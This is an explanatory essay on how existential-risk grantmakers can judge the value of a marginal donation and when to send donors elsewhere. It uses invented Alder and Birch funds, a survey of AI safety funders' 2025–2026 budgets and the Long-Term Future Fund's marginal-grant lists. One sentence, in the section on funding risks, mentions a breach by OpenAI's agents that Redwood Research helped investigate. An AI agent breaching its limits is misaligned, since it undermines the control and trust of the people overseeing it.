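# When a grantmaker should advise donors to give elsewhere: deciding where the next dollar against existential risk should go

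## The decision and the terms needed to make it

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, and many funders group work on them under the wider label "global catastrophic risk". Private donors pay for a good deal of the research and advocacy meant to reduce these risks, often through funds whose managers choose the recipients.

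When those managers come to believe that a donor's next gift would do more good elsewhere, they can either take the money anyway or tell the donor. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mostly on global health, promises in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) to tell donors if its funding ever reaches a level where better options exist. The choice became a practical one for existential risk in 2026, when the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund closed both, as Giving What We Can, a group that advises donors, explained in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

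### The parties

The donor has money to give and, usually, little time to study where it should go. A public fund pools gifts of any size, and its managers choose the grants. EA Funds' *Why donate to Effective Altruism Funds?* describes a version in which the donor picks a cause and specialists decide what to fund within it. The grantee is the final recipient of the money, which might be a research group, a think tank or one person on a stipend.

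An evaluator of funds advises donors on which funds to trust. Giving What We Can began doing this in 2023, reasoning that more than a dozen grantmakers and charity evaluators now compete for the same donors and some of them disagree. Its researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation in that first round, including planning and correspondence. That is enough time to check a fund's methods but probably not to learn what the fund would do with another $1,000, so donors still depend heavily on the fund's managers for that.

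An anchor funder is a funder so large in a field that its choices determine what is left for others. In AI safety this is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mainly spends the money of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. A smaller fund's list of unfunded applications depends heavily on what the anchor funder has already funded, declined or not yet considered.

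### What the next dollar buys

The marginal dollar is the next dollar a fund receives, valued by the grant it makes possible. The average dollar's value is the total good the fund does divided by its total spending. The two values differ because sensible managers fund their best applications first.

The Alder Fund, an invented public fund, has raised $1,000,000 this year and has seven applications to consider. Its managers score them in "units of good", each unit being some fixed, small reduction in existential risk. There is no agreed unit of this kind for existential risk, but GiveWell has one for global health. In the discussion under GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024), a staff member valued averting a young child's death from malaria at 116 units and $1,000 in cash transfers at 3.4. Alder's managers are doing the same thing with much less reliable inputs.

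| Rank | Application | Cost | Units per $1,000 | Average down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge salary for a safety researcher | $50,000 | 40 | 40.0 |
| 2 | Pilot of a DNA-synthesis screening tool | $150,000 | 22 | 26.5 |
| 3 | Study of nuclear crisis hotlines | $200,000 | 16 | 21.3 |
| 4 | Second year of an AI evaluation group | $250,000 | 12 | 17.7 |
| 5 | Policy fellowship | $350,000 | 10 | 15.0 |
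| 6 | Second cohort of the fellowship | $300,000 | 6 | 12.9 |
| 7 | Conference and travel grants | $400,000 | 4 | 10.8 |

Alder's money runs out after the fifth grant. By then it has bought 15,000 units for $1,000,000, an average of 15 per $1,000. If a donor now adds $1,000, it goes towards the second fellowship cohort, which yields only 6 units per $1,000. That 6 is an expected value, because $1,000 covers a three-hundredth of the cohort and buys nothing until the rest is raised. Coefficient Giving calls an application in that position the "marginal opportunity", meaning the strongest one a funder cannot pay for without more money. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* warns the fund's donors against assuming that a gift pays for a charity's average work, let alone its best.

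How far apart are the two figures likely to be? One rough answer comes from a guess by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (2017) stretches that guess over all scales, which Karnofsky did not, and gets a curve on which total good G grows as roughly the 0.3 power of funding F, since 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2. The slope of such a curve is easy to find:

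G = k × F^0.3, so dG/dF = 0.3 × G/F

G/F is the average value of a dollar, so on this curve the marginal dollar is worth about 30% of the average dollar, whatever the size of the fund. Alder's ratio is 6 to 15, or 40%. The exponent is only a guess, but a gap of about this size shouldn't surprise anyone who has ranked applications.

Some funders build this way of thinking into their grant rounds. In an S-process, evaluators state how the value of each further dollar falls as an applicant receives more, and an algorithm allocates the money. The S stands for "simulation" because, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the funder can use these judgments to try out many ways of dividing the decision among the evaluators before choosing one.

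### Bars, and room below them

A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. Managers can't decide when to send donors elsewhere just by checking whether their next grant clears their own bar, because the bar usually changes with how much money they have. GiveWell sets its bar at a level where it expects to be able to fund everything it finds above it. When its staff foresaw more funding in 2026, they lowered the bar from 8 times their benchmark to 6 times, and they estimated that the change might lead them to fund around $90 million of grants they would otherwise have turned down. Most of GiveWell's grants are still well above the bar, so here too the average grant has a higher expected value per dollar than the marginal one.

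A fund can reasonably lower its bar when more money comes in, but it will then nearly always find another grant on its list that qualifies. Alder's managers could fund their way down to the travel grants and meet their own standard at every step. To learn whether the next gift should go elsewhere, they have to compare the grants on their list with those another grantmaker would fund.

Room for more funding is how much more money an organisation or fund could use before its value per dollar falls below a stated bar, so any claim about it has to include the bar. Alder has room for $300,000 at a bar of 5 units per $1,000, but none at a bar of 9. The Centre for Effective Altruism calls this a "relative" funding gap because it depends on how much it costs to do good at the next best option. If the best option outside Alder fell from 9 units per $1,000 to 5, Alder's room would rise from nothing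 to $300,000 without any change at Alder.

An organisation can also lack room for more funding because something other than money limits its work. GiveWell argued that the surgery charity Smile Train needed surgeons more than funds for its core programme, and that the relief effort after Japan's 2011 earthquake had no room at all, since the Japanese government could pay for the best response possible. Earmarking a gift for a programme that looks good doesn't solve the problem, because the charity can usually move its unrestricted money to other programmes, leaving that one the size it would have been anyway.

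### Five things a fund can tell its donors

Managers who doubt the value of the next gift could give donors different kinds of advice, and the evidence they need depends on which kind they give.

Managers can honestly give donors the bluntest advice, "stop giving to us", as long as they believe the next dollar would do less good with them than wherever the donor would give it without their advice. In *Our impact*, Giving What We Can commits to a similar minimum for its own budget, saying it would have to reconsider its work if a dollar spent on running costs raised less than a dollar for effective charities. It estimates that it raised an extra $16 million in 2025 at a cost of $2.3 million, or about $7 for each dollar spent. That ratio is an average, so the last $100,000 of the budget could have raised less than it cost even if the budget as a whole did very well.

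"Stop above a cap" is gentler. The managers name a total and ask for no money beyond it. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) sets out a plan to post a notice once a recommended charity looked sure to reach its maximum, meaning the most it could take before seriously diminishing returns. A cap suits a fund whose grants drop sharply in value at some point, as Alder's do. The value falls from 10 to 6 once the first five grants are funded, so $1,000,000 is the right cap against any outside option worth between 6 and 10, and the managers don't need to know its exact value. If the value declined smoothly, the cap would move with every revision of that estimate, and donors could fairly question the managers' choice of cap.

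To advise "give to this named alternative", the managers have to judge how much good the next dollar would do at another organisation as well as at their own, and they put their reputation behind the answer. It's also the only one of the five options that leaves the donor with no further research to do.

Sometimes the right advice is "give elsewhere if you hold certain values". EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives similar advice based on a factual belief, saying that people who doubt that AI will be transformative or dangerous should probably donate elsewhere. Advice based on values might apply to a donor who cares much more about preventing nuclear war than about anything else on Alder's list. The managers can give either kind of advice without deciding whether the donor is right.

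Finally, a fund can advise donors to wait. This makes sense if the managers expect better grants, or better information about them, fairly soon. An evaluator of funds can also hold the money for donors. For example, Giving What We Can plans to hold some or all of what its catastrophic-risk fund receives from October 2026 until it finishes a set of evaluations in early 2027.

A fund can combine these. Alder's managers might ask for gifts up to $1,000,000 and name another recipient for everything above that.

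### The basic rule

Write v_own for the value of the next dollar in the fund, v_alt for its value at the alternative, and p for the share of redirected money that arrives there. Advice to give elsewhere is sound when

p × v_alt > v_own

The share of redirected money that never reaches the recommended alternative, 1 − p, is leakage. A gift that stays with Alder because the donor ignored the advice was never redirected, so it doesn't count toward p. The rule gives leaked money no value, which slightly undervalues the advice, since that money may still fund something decent.

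Large funders already reason this way about their own money. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) argues that in global health, if two funders' bars differ, anyone who can shift money towards the one with the higher bar does more good with the same money, and should continue until the bars meet. To compare the bars, its staff first had to put them in one unit. Under Coefficient Giving's new bar, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which came out at roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, against GiveWell's own 6. Coefficient Giving did not need a p because it was moving its own grants, but a fund that advises donors can't control where they give.

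Alder could send donors to the Birch Fund, also invented, which works on the same risks. Birch's next $1,000 would yield 9 units, against Alder's 6. But across everything it has paid for this year, Birch averages only 11 units per $1,000, well below Alder's 15. A donor who compares track records will therefore pick Alder and lose 3 units on every $1,000. Alder's managers could make a worse mistake by comparing their own average of 15 with the 9 from Birch's next grant and concluding that they should keep every dollar. They could easily do this in good faith, because they know their own past successes far better than they know the grants Birch is waiting to fund.

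Suppose a donor is about to give Alder $100,000 and p = 1, so every redirected dollar reaches Birch. The gift would buy 600 units at Alder and 900 at Birch. Advising the donor to give to Birch instead looks clearly right, and it casts no doubt on Alder's past grants, since all five beat 9 units per $1,000. Birch's figure holds only while it still has grants at 9 to make. If enough of Alder's donors followed the advice, Birch would work down its list until its next grant was no better than Alder's, and Alder would no longer have a reason to redirect donors.

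Even for a single gift, the comparison leaves out offsetting, delay and leakage. Offsetting happens when one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same recipient, as when a wedding guest in GiveWell's example skips the toaster that another guest has already bought. Delay matters because a dollar that Birch spends in two years may not be worth what it would be worth today. Setting p at 1 assumes there is no leakage. All three factors come in later, and each changes Alder's numbers.

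## Who funds work on existential risk, and how the money is organised

The example so far has included only two funds, Alder and Birch. Real funds of their size work alongside one very large foundation, a few advisers to wealthy donors and about a dozen smaller funders, and what these others fund largely determines which applications are left. Managers who want to recommend an alternative also need to know who can accept the donor's money. Some of the biggest funders deal only with donors who give six figures or more, so a donor with $5,000 can't give to them.

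### The anchor and the advisers to large donors

Coefficient Giving's staff find most of their grants through their own research instead of waiting for applications. Good Ventures, which supplies most of the money, sometimes declines grants that the staff think are outstanding. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures.

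Coefficient Giving's staff can offer such grants to outside donors. In late 2025 they were advising more than 20 donors, and they look for people who give at least $250,000 a year. They wrote that they could typically recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. This is partly because many of their best grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any one funder, so each dollar from someone else lets Good Ventures add roughly another. A group that works on European policy also gains from having visibly European funders. Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors when it published that estimate and has greatly increased its AI spending since, so the estimate is decent evidence that the funding gaps exist but weak evidence of how cost-effective it is to fill them today.

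Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, moves most of its money by advising donors. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and the donor makes the final decision. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, an investigation has two stages, and a grant goes forward only if at least two staff members regard it as exceptional. The donor then gets a written report that includes the best case against the grant and some predictions to check later. The advice is for people who give at least $1 million a year, and Longview's private funds are open to those giving more than $100,000, according to the 1 November edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Smaller donors could previously use Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, one of the two public funds that closed in 2026.

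### Rounds of recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds that distribute other people's money. Until 2026, that money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time "recommenders" judge the applications, and a procedure called the S-process converts their judgments into grant amounts. In 2025, twelve recommenders advised Tallinn on a round that was to distribute $34.92 million. The fund then published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of grants beyond the level Tallinn had funded, so that other donors could fund them. Such a list is unusually useful to a grantmaker looking for an alternative to recommend, because it shows what another funder's next dollars would have funded.

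The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that its 2026 rounds would distribute $20 million to $40 million in total. According to Manifund, the Main Round alone distributed $63.13 million in 115 grants, with results from three smaller rounds still to come in November. Tallinn gave $34.1 million of the Main Round, almost exactly the amount recommended to him the year before. The other $29 million came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Good Ventures. The fund's near doubling in size therefore came mostly from the anchor funder's own donor rather than from independent money.

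Lightcone Commons, which the organiser Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, runs a similar process for several donors at once and expects to distribute around $45 million in its first round. Tallinn and Moskovitz are both among the funders. New donors need only some real chance of giving $50,000 or more in the coming round, so it is open to people whom Longview would not advise.

### Funds and platforms open to small gifts

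Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs give, runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund that anyone can donate to. It's the closest real counterpart to Alder. In 2025 the fund received $8.25 million and granted $1.68 million to ten projects, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report*. The grants ranged from about $40,000 to $400,000 and mostly funded unofficial talks between experts from rival powers. The fund's balance in December was $7.46 million, enough for more than four years of grants at the 2025 pace, though the managers expected to spend most of it within a few quarters.

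Founders Pledge's staff have built their strategy around the anchor funder's weaknesses. According to the organisation's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, they look for gaps where the largest funders' money is too slow, too politically constrained or too closely associated with particular people.

In August 2026, EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $0.9 million from the old fund. It has one full-time head, takes applications from anyone, and typically pays $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals, new organisations and new projects. The old fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and the new one had published no grants by 1 November.

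Several of the old fund's managers plan to keep making grants part-time, some of them through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spin-off they announced in 2023. That fund currently pays only for projects its own people find. It has also put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round, so Lightcone's evaluators may end up deciding how a gift to the fund is spent.

On a regranting platform, donors can choose who selects the grants. Applicants to Manifund post their proposals publicly, and a donor either funds a project directly or gives to a "regrantor", who spends a budget on their own judgement. In the first ten months of 2026, about $7 million reached some 167 projects this way, an average of roughly $42,000 each.

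Donors who would rather not pick a fund can give to Giving What We Can's catastrophic-risk fund and leave the choice to its researchers. Those researchers have fewer public funds to choose from than they had a year ago.

### Money tied to AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, and Manifund estimates that it will give $250 million in 2026. Its staff choose the recipients, and AI safety groups have no way to apply. The money comes under its "AI resilience" programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so only some of it bears on existential risk. In June the staff said they were finalising more than $130 million of these grants. By 1 November they had not published a list of recipients, which makes it very hard for other funders to account for the foundation's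 grants when planning their own.

Some of the most important grantees refuse money tied to AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told the news site Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies or their executives (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from the large labs. The Astralis Foundation, which pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. A small donor with no ties to the industry can therefore be more useful to a group that audits AI companies than the donor's budget would suggest.

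Coefficient Giving has a similar problem, because it invests in some AI companies as well as making grants. By default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect.

### The sums, 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Its staff expect the 2026 total to pass $1 billion. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and the 2026 total had passed $150 million by September. These figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which also announces its largest AI safety grant so far. The grant gives $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment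 research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Good Ventures is also giving faster in other causes. On 30 November, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that it would give a further $3.5 billion for global health in those two years.

Manifund's bulletin allows a comparison with other AI safety funders. Many of its entries are best guesses, and a small amount of money is counted twice, for instance when one funder gives through another.

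| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic (a Swiss nonprofit) | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
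| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 is higher than the $351 million above because Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, whose categories have different boundaries.

On these numbers the anchor's share falls from 72% to 54%, which would be a significant change in how the field works. But the two biggest entries below it are among the least certain. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an outside estimate. Without those two, the anchor's share falls from 81% in 2025 to 71% in 2026. An informal estimate from mid-2026 put giving to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion for the year, with about $1.2 billion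 of that, or three quarters, coming from Coefficient. Its author counted somewhat selectively and assumed a larger Coefficient budget than Manifund does.

The range of half to three quarters is wide, but one funder dominates the field at either end of it. If anything, the range understates that dominance, because Moskovitz's gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons are counted as coming from other donors.

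Biosecurity funding may be just as concentrated. Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year to catastrophic biosecurity, so Coefficient's $150 million is probably a very large share. Nuclear risk receives even less funding.

An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that the big AI funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. That could change quickly. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

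### A $2 million fund beside the anchor

A fund that gives away $2 million a year, slightly more than Founders Pledge's fund granted in 2025, gives 0.2% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. In a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient staff member wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Even the lower figure is fifteen times what the whole fund gives away in a year.

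A small fund can still be a major funder in a small enough niche. Founders Pledge estimates that all philanthropists together give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy involving the United States. A $2 million fund that specialised in it could be the niche's anchor funder, and its managers would then have to worry about how their decisions affect everyone else.

The anchor also leaves good work unfunded for reasons that have little to do with quality. A commenter under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* named five organisations that could absorb another $10 million and asked why they still had gaps. The reply from Coefficient's side said that a group may want money from other funders, may be waiting in a queue for renewal, or may have found new uses for money since its last grant, as staff can't re-investigate every grantee every few months. In any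 of these cases, Alder could find a grant well above Coefficient's own bar. But a group may also lack money because its next project falls below that bar, and then Alder would be funding something worse than Coefficient's marginal grant, by Coefficient's estimate. Alder's managers therefore have to find out which explanation applies.

Public records of existential-risk funding are incomplete. In October 2026, the two Coefficient grant lists that Manifund used showed about $287 million for the year but omitted a $160 million grant to Resolution.

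### When the anchor moves its bar

Suppose the anchor raises its bar and drops a $300,000 biosecurity project, which is 0.03% of its $1 billion budget. Alder's managers rate the project at 14 units per $1,000, so it enters their list above the AI evaluation group. Alder's $1,000,000 now covers everything down to and including that group, with $50,000 left towards the policy fellowship, so the next $1,000 buys 10 units instead of 6. A $100,000 gift would buy 1,000 units at Alder and 900 at Birch, which makes the advice to give to Birch wrong.

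If the anchor instead lowers its bar and pays for the evaluation group, Alder has $250,000 to spend further down its list. That covers all but $50,000 of the second fellowship cohort. The same $100,000 gift would then buy 300 units from the cohort and 200 from the travel grants, 500 in all, which strengthens the case for Birch. But Birch has the same anchor, so its 9 could also change. Alder's managers should recheck both figures whenever the anchor changes its plans.

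The curve from the Centre for Effective Altruism gives a rough idea of the effect across the field. If total good grows as the 0.3 power of funding F, then

value of the next dollar ∝ F^(−0.7)

If Coefficient's giving grew from $409 million to $1 billion and every other funder gave the same amount as before, the 2025 total would rise from $566 million to $1,157 million, and the next dollar would be worth about 61% of what it was. An extra $2 million from a small fund would lower the next dollar's value by about a quarter of 1%.

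The true fall is probably smaller than 39%, because the curve assumes a fixed stock of projects. Coefficient Giving is trying to enlarge that stock, most directly through Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations. Its staff say their main constraint is a shortage of staff time.

### When the source of the money fails

In 2022 the field suddenly lost a large funder, the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, whose money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. When the exchange collapsed amid fraud, nonprofits did not receive promised grants they had counted on, and grants already paid became subject to clawback (legal recovery of the money), as Transformer recounts.

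Today's large funders aren't fraudulent as FTX was, but several may be exposed to AI share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth, citing Redwood Research, which helped investigate a breach by OpenAI's agents and depends on Coefficient's money.

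A crash would probably not affect past grants, since donors would have earned the money legitimately, but it could shrink several funders' budgets at once. Gifts from people whose wealth is unrelated to AI would then be much harder to replace. One commenter on Chen's questions wondered whether funding would also be worth much less after a crash, presumably because slower AI progress would make the danger less urgent.

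## Estimating what the next dollar would buy in your own fund

However the anchor's plans change, a fund's managers have the best evidence about what their next dollar would buy, because they have read the applications. They can rank the applications by value per dollar, add up the costs until they reach their expected budget, and look closely at the grants just below that cutoff. Then they can ask how the cutoff would move if donors gave more or less.

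### Ranking the applications

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made such an estimate in the winter of 2022–23, after the collapse of FTX had left more projects competing for its money. Its staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made on AI, pandemics and related causes over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. They divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. According to *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, they decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and grants in the fifth only under certain conditions, such as needing little time to investigate. About 40% of the money they had granted in those 18 months would have met the stricter standard, and about 70% the looser one.

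A list of past grants was enough for this purpose, because the funding bar was rising and the staff only had to decide which kinds of grant to stop making. Managers who want to know what extra money would buy have to also list the applications they rejected.

Staff were told, roughly, to rank one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. This favours big grants. On Alder's list, the policy fellowship would rank first, with a total of 3,500 units against 2,000 for the bridge salary, although the salary does four times as much good per dollar. Holden Karnofsky, who merged the staff's rankings, later decided that impact per dollar was the better test and suspected that most staff had used it anyway.

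Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since the first $1 million can be worth much more to a project than the next. Alder's managers can do the same with the two largest grants they funded. The AI evaluation group asked for its core staff and one more engineer, and the fellowship could run with eight places instead of fourteen. Splitting both, and leaving out the travel grants at the bottom, gives eight possible grants:

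| Rank | Grant or part of a grant | Cost | Units per $1,000 | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bridge salary for a safety researcher | $50,000 | 40 | $50,000 |
| 2 | Pilot of a DNA-synthesis screening tool | $150,000 | 22 | $200,000 |
| 3 | Study of nuclear crisis hotlines | $200,000 | 16 | $400,000 |
| 4 | AI evaluation group: core staff | $150,000 | 14 | $550,000 |
| 5 | Policy fellowship: first eight places | $200,000 | 11.5 | $750,000 |
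| 6 | AI evaluation group: extra engineer | $100,000 | 9 | $850,000 |
| 7 | Policy fellowship: last six places | $150,000 | 8 | $1,000,000 |
| 8 | Second cohort of the fellowship | $300,000 | 6 | $1,300,000 |

The first seven rows still cost $1,000,000 and yield 15,000 units, and the next dollar still buys 6 units per $1,000. But the fellowship's average of 10 units per $1,000 includes six places that yield only 8, fewer than the 9 Birch could get for the same money. If Birch is the alternative, a cap of $850,000 would have been better than $1,000,000.

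Alder's managers also have to guess where the line will fall, since they don't yet know what donors will give. With $900,000 the next dollar would go to the last fellowship places, at 8 units per $1,000. With $1,100,000 it would go to the second cohort, at 6, and with $1,400,000 to the travel grants, at 4. If the managers give the middle figure a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, the expected value of the next dollar is

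0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 6 units per $1,000

A fund's budget includes the money it already holds and the gifts donors are likely to make anyway. The EA Infrastructure Fund (2021), which supports community-building and similar projects and is a sister of the Long-Term Future Fund, counted both when it estimated its funding gap in a grant report. Its managers expected to find valuable grants worth $3 million to $6 million that year and held about $2.3 million, so they could use another $0.7 million to $3.7 million. After they subtracted the donations they expected by November, their median guess for the remaining gap was only $500,000.

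A foundation that spends its own capital can choose its budget. Open Philanthropy set its budget by asking how long the money would last. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, spending 8% of the starting capital each year exhausts it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% exhausts it in about 50.

Funders that use an S-process can calculate what a larger budget would fund. To find the extra opportunities it published in 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated its round with another $5 million in the budget. The recommenders' judgments already covered the extra money, so nobody had to make new ones.

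Few funders have units like Alder's. Karnofsky and others tried to estimate the value per dollar of grants against existential risk, but he found none of the results convincing enough to override more informal judgement. Managers are therefore usually more confident about which of two grants is better than about how much better it is.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's three lists

The most detailed public example comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in early-stage projects and made many small grants. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it funded 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of $34,600. In August 2023 the fund told donors what it might buy with anything from $100,000 to $10 million over the next six months.

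At this fund, one manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund paid if the average passed a threshold. To build the list, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. Parikh and a fellow manager, Linch Zhang, then picked grants at random from each budget range, and Zhang combined and altered them to create fictional ones.

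| Budget for six months | Score needed | Fictional examples of what the extra money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | not given | A year's stipend for a computer scientist to look for new ways that AI models fail ($55,000); three weeks' work with a biosecurity group ($4,000) |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year's research on how language models work internally ($120,000); four months for a physics student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
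| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months' support for a recent graduate working on safety evaluations ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a blog series ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer scientist whose earlier grant had no substantial results ($85,000); a project-management workshop ($10,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | A master's degree in conflict and security ($75,000); travel to present a paper the managers thought unimportant ($2,000) |

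The fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises, so a donor's next gift would have gone to grants like those in the $5 million row. A fund with $1.2 million, for example, would have paid for nearly everything in the first two rows and up to $200,000 of the third. The managers had set their threshold at 2.9, up from 2.0 before November 2022, because money was short.

At both ends of the range, the managers expected to do something other than work down the list, because a fund can be too small to be worth running or too big to spend its next dollar well. With only $100,000, many of them would probably have quit, and the rest would have thought it more important to refer applicants to other funders than to allocate the money. With $10 million, they might have looked for better projects themselves or reconsidered their general policy against saving.

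By November 2023 the fund had received more donations, and its managers could describe much more specifically what the next dollar would buy. They published ten fictionalised versions of the most promising applications they had recently turned down for lack of money. These ranged from $7,000 to $130,000 and totalled $467,000. One would have paid a former academic $25,000 to study how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. Another would have given an engineer $50,000 for a six-month move into AI safety, and a third would have spent $10,000 on an immigration lawyer so that a British policy researcher could qualify for jobs in the US government. One of the managers said that grants just above the funding bar looked much the same, and that he saw no sharp fall in quality at that point.

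In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published a third list, this time including both grants it had narrowly accepted and ones it had narrowly rejected. The nine examples totalled $566,000. The smallest was $6,000 for weekend work on replacing parts of neural networks with readable programs, and the largest was $175,000 for three years of a PhD on predicting the behaviour of AI systems. Another was $105,000 for ten months' work on security standards for DNA synthesis.

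A reader asked which of the nine had passed, and whether the others would have passed if the applicants had asked for 10–25% less. If quality changes as little around the bar as it did a year earlier, the missing verdicts don't matter much to donors. They would still matter a lot to a manager who wants to state a cap, because a cap works best where quality clearly drops.

### What such lists leave out

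Lists like these give donors something concrete to compare with their other options. One reader of the August list had been considering donating elsewhere because they had too little information about how the fund worked, but now expected to keep giving. Donors still can't check the ranking, though, because the managers' decisions depended strongly on each applicant's ability and fit with the project, and the managers left out most of what they knew about the applicants.

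The scores are also imprecise, because managers used them mainly to judge whether applications would pass the threshold and took little care over those clearly above or below it. A score of 2.9 is better than one of 2.0, but the scale doesn't show whether it means 20% more good per dollar or five times as much. Donors need that ratio to decide whether to give elsewhere. Managers could estimate it roughly by taking a few grants near the threshold and asking how many copies of one they would trade for another.

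A random sample of grants also underrepresents large grants relative to their share of the money. One commenter pointed out that about 90% of the fund's grants were between $2,000 and $169,000. A grant at the top of that range uses about 85 times as much money as one at the bottom, but both were equally likely to be chosen as examples. Choosing grants with probability proportional to their size would better show donors where their money is likely to go.

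The applications a fund receives depend on its bar. The managers warned applicants not to imitate the examples in the higher tiers, because they thought projects succeed largely when they suit the people doing them. One reader commented that the list made their own work look less worth funding. If good applicants hold back for this reason, the pool gets worse even if the budget stays the same. More money could have the opposite effect by attracting people who wouldn't otherwise have applied. The managers assumed that more money would not improve the applications, and called this assumption conservative, so the lower tiers may look worse than the applications a richer fund would have received.

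Managers can also move an application up the ranking by offering less money. If the applicant does the same work for 20% less, value per dollar rises by a quarter, which would take Alder's second cohort from 6 to 7.5. The Long-Term Future Fund made such counter-offers fairly regularly, though many applicants had other options that made a 20% cut unattractive.

Each score also depends on judgement. Zhang described a common borderline case, in which a strong recent graduate wants to spend six to twelve months on a project that a well-known mentor likes and the fund's managers don't. To score that application, the managers have to predict the graduate's career and decide how far to trust the mentor's judgement over their own. They can't quickly settle either question from a record of past results.

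Suppose Alder's scores are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The 6 for the second cohort then means something between 3 and 12, and Birch's 9 falls within that range. Averaging the scores of several grants near the line helps. With five of them, and errors that are independent, the typical factor shrinks from 2 to

2^(1/√5) ≈ 1.36

An average of 6 would then mean something between about 4.4 and 8.2. This is a good reason for managers to look at nine or ten near misses instead of one. Looking at more near misses does not correct errors that all the scores share, such as an exaggerated belief in the value of fellowships.

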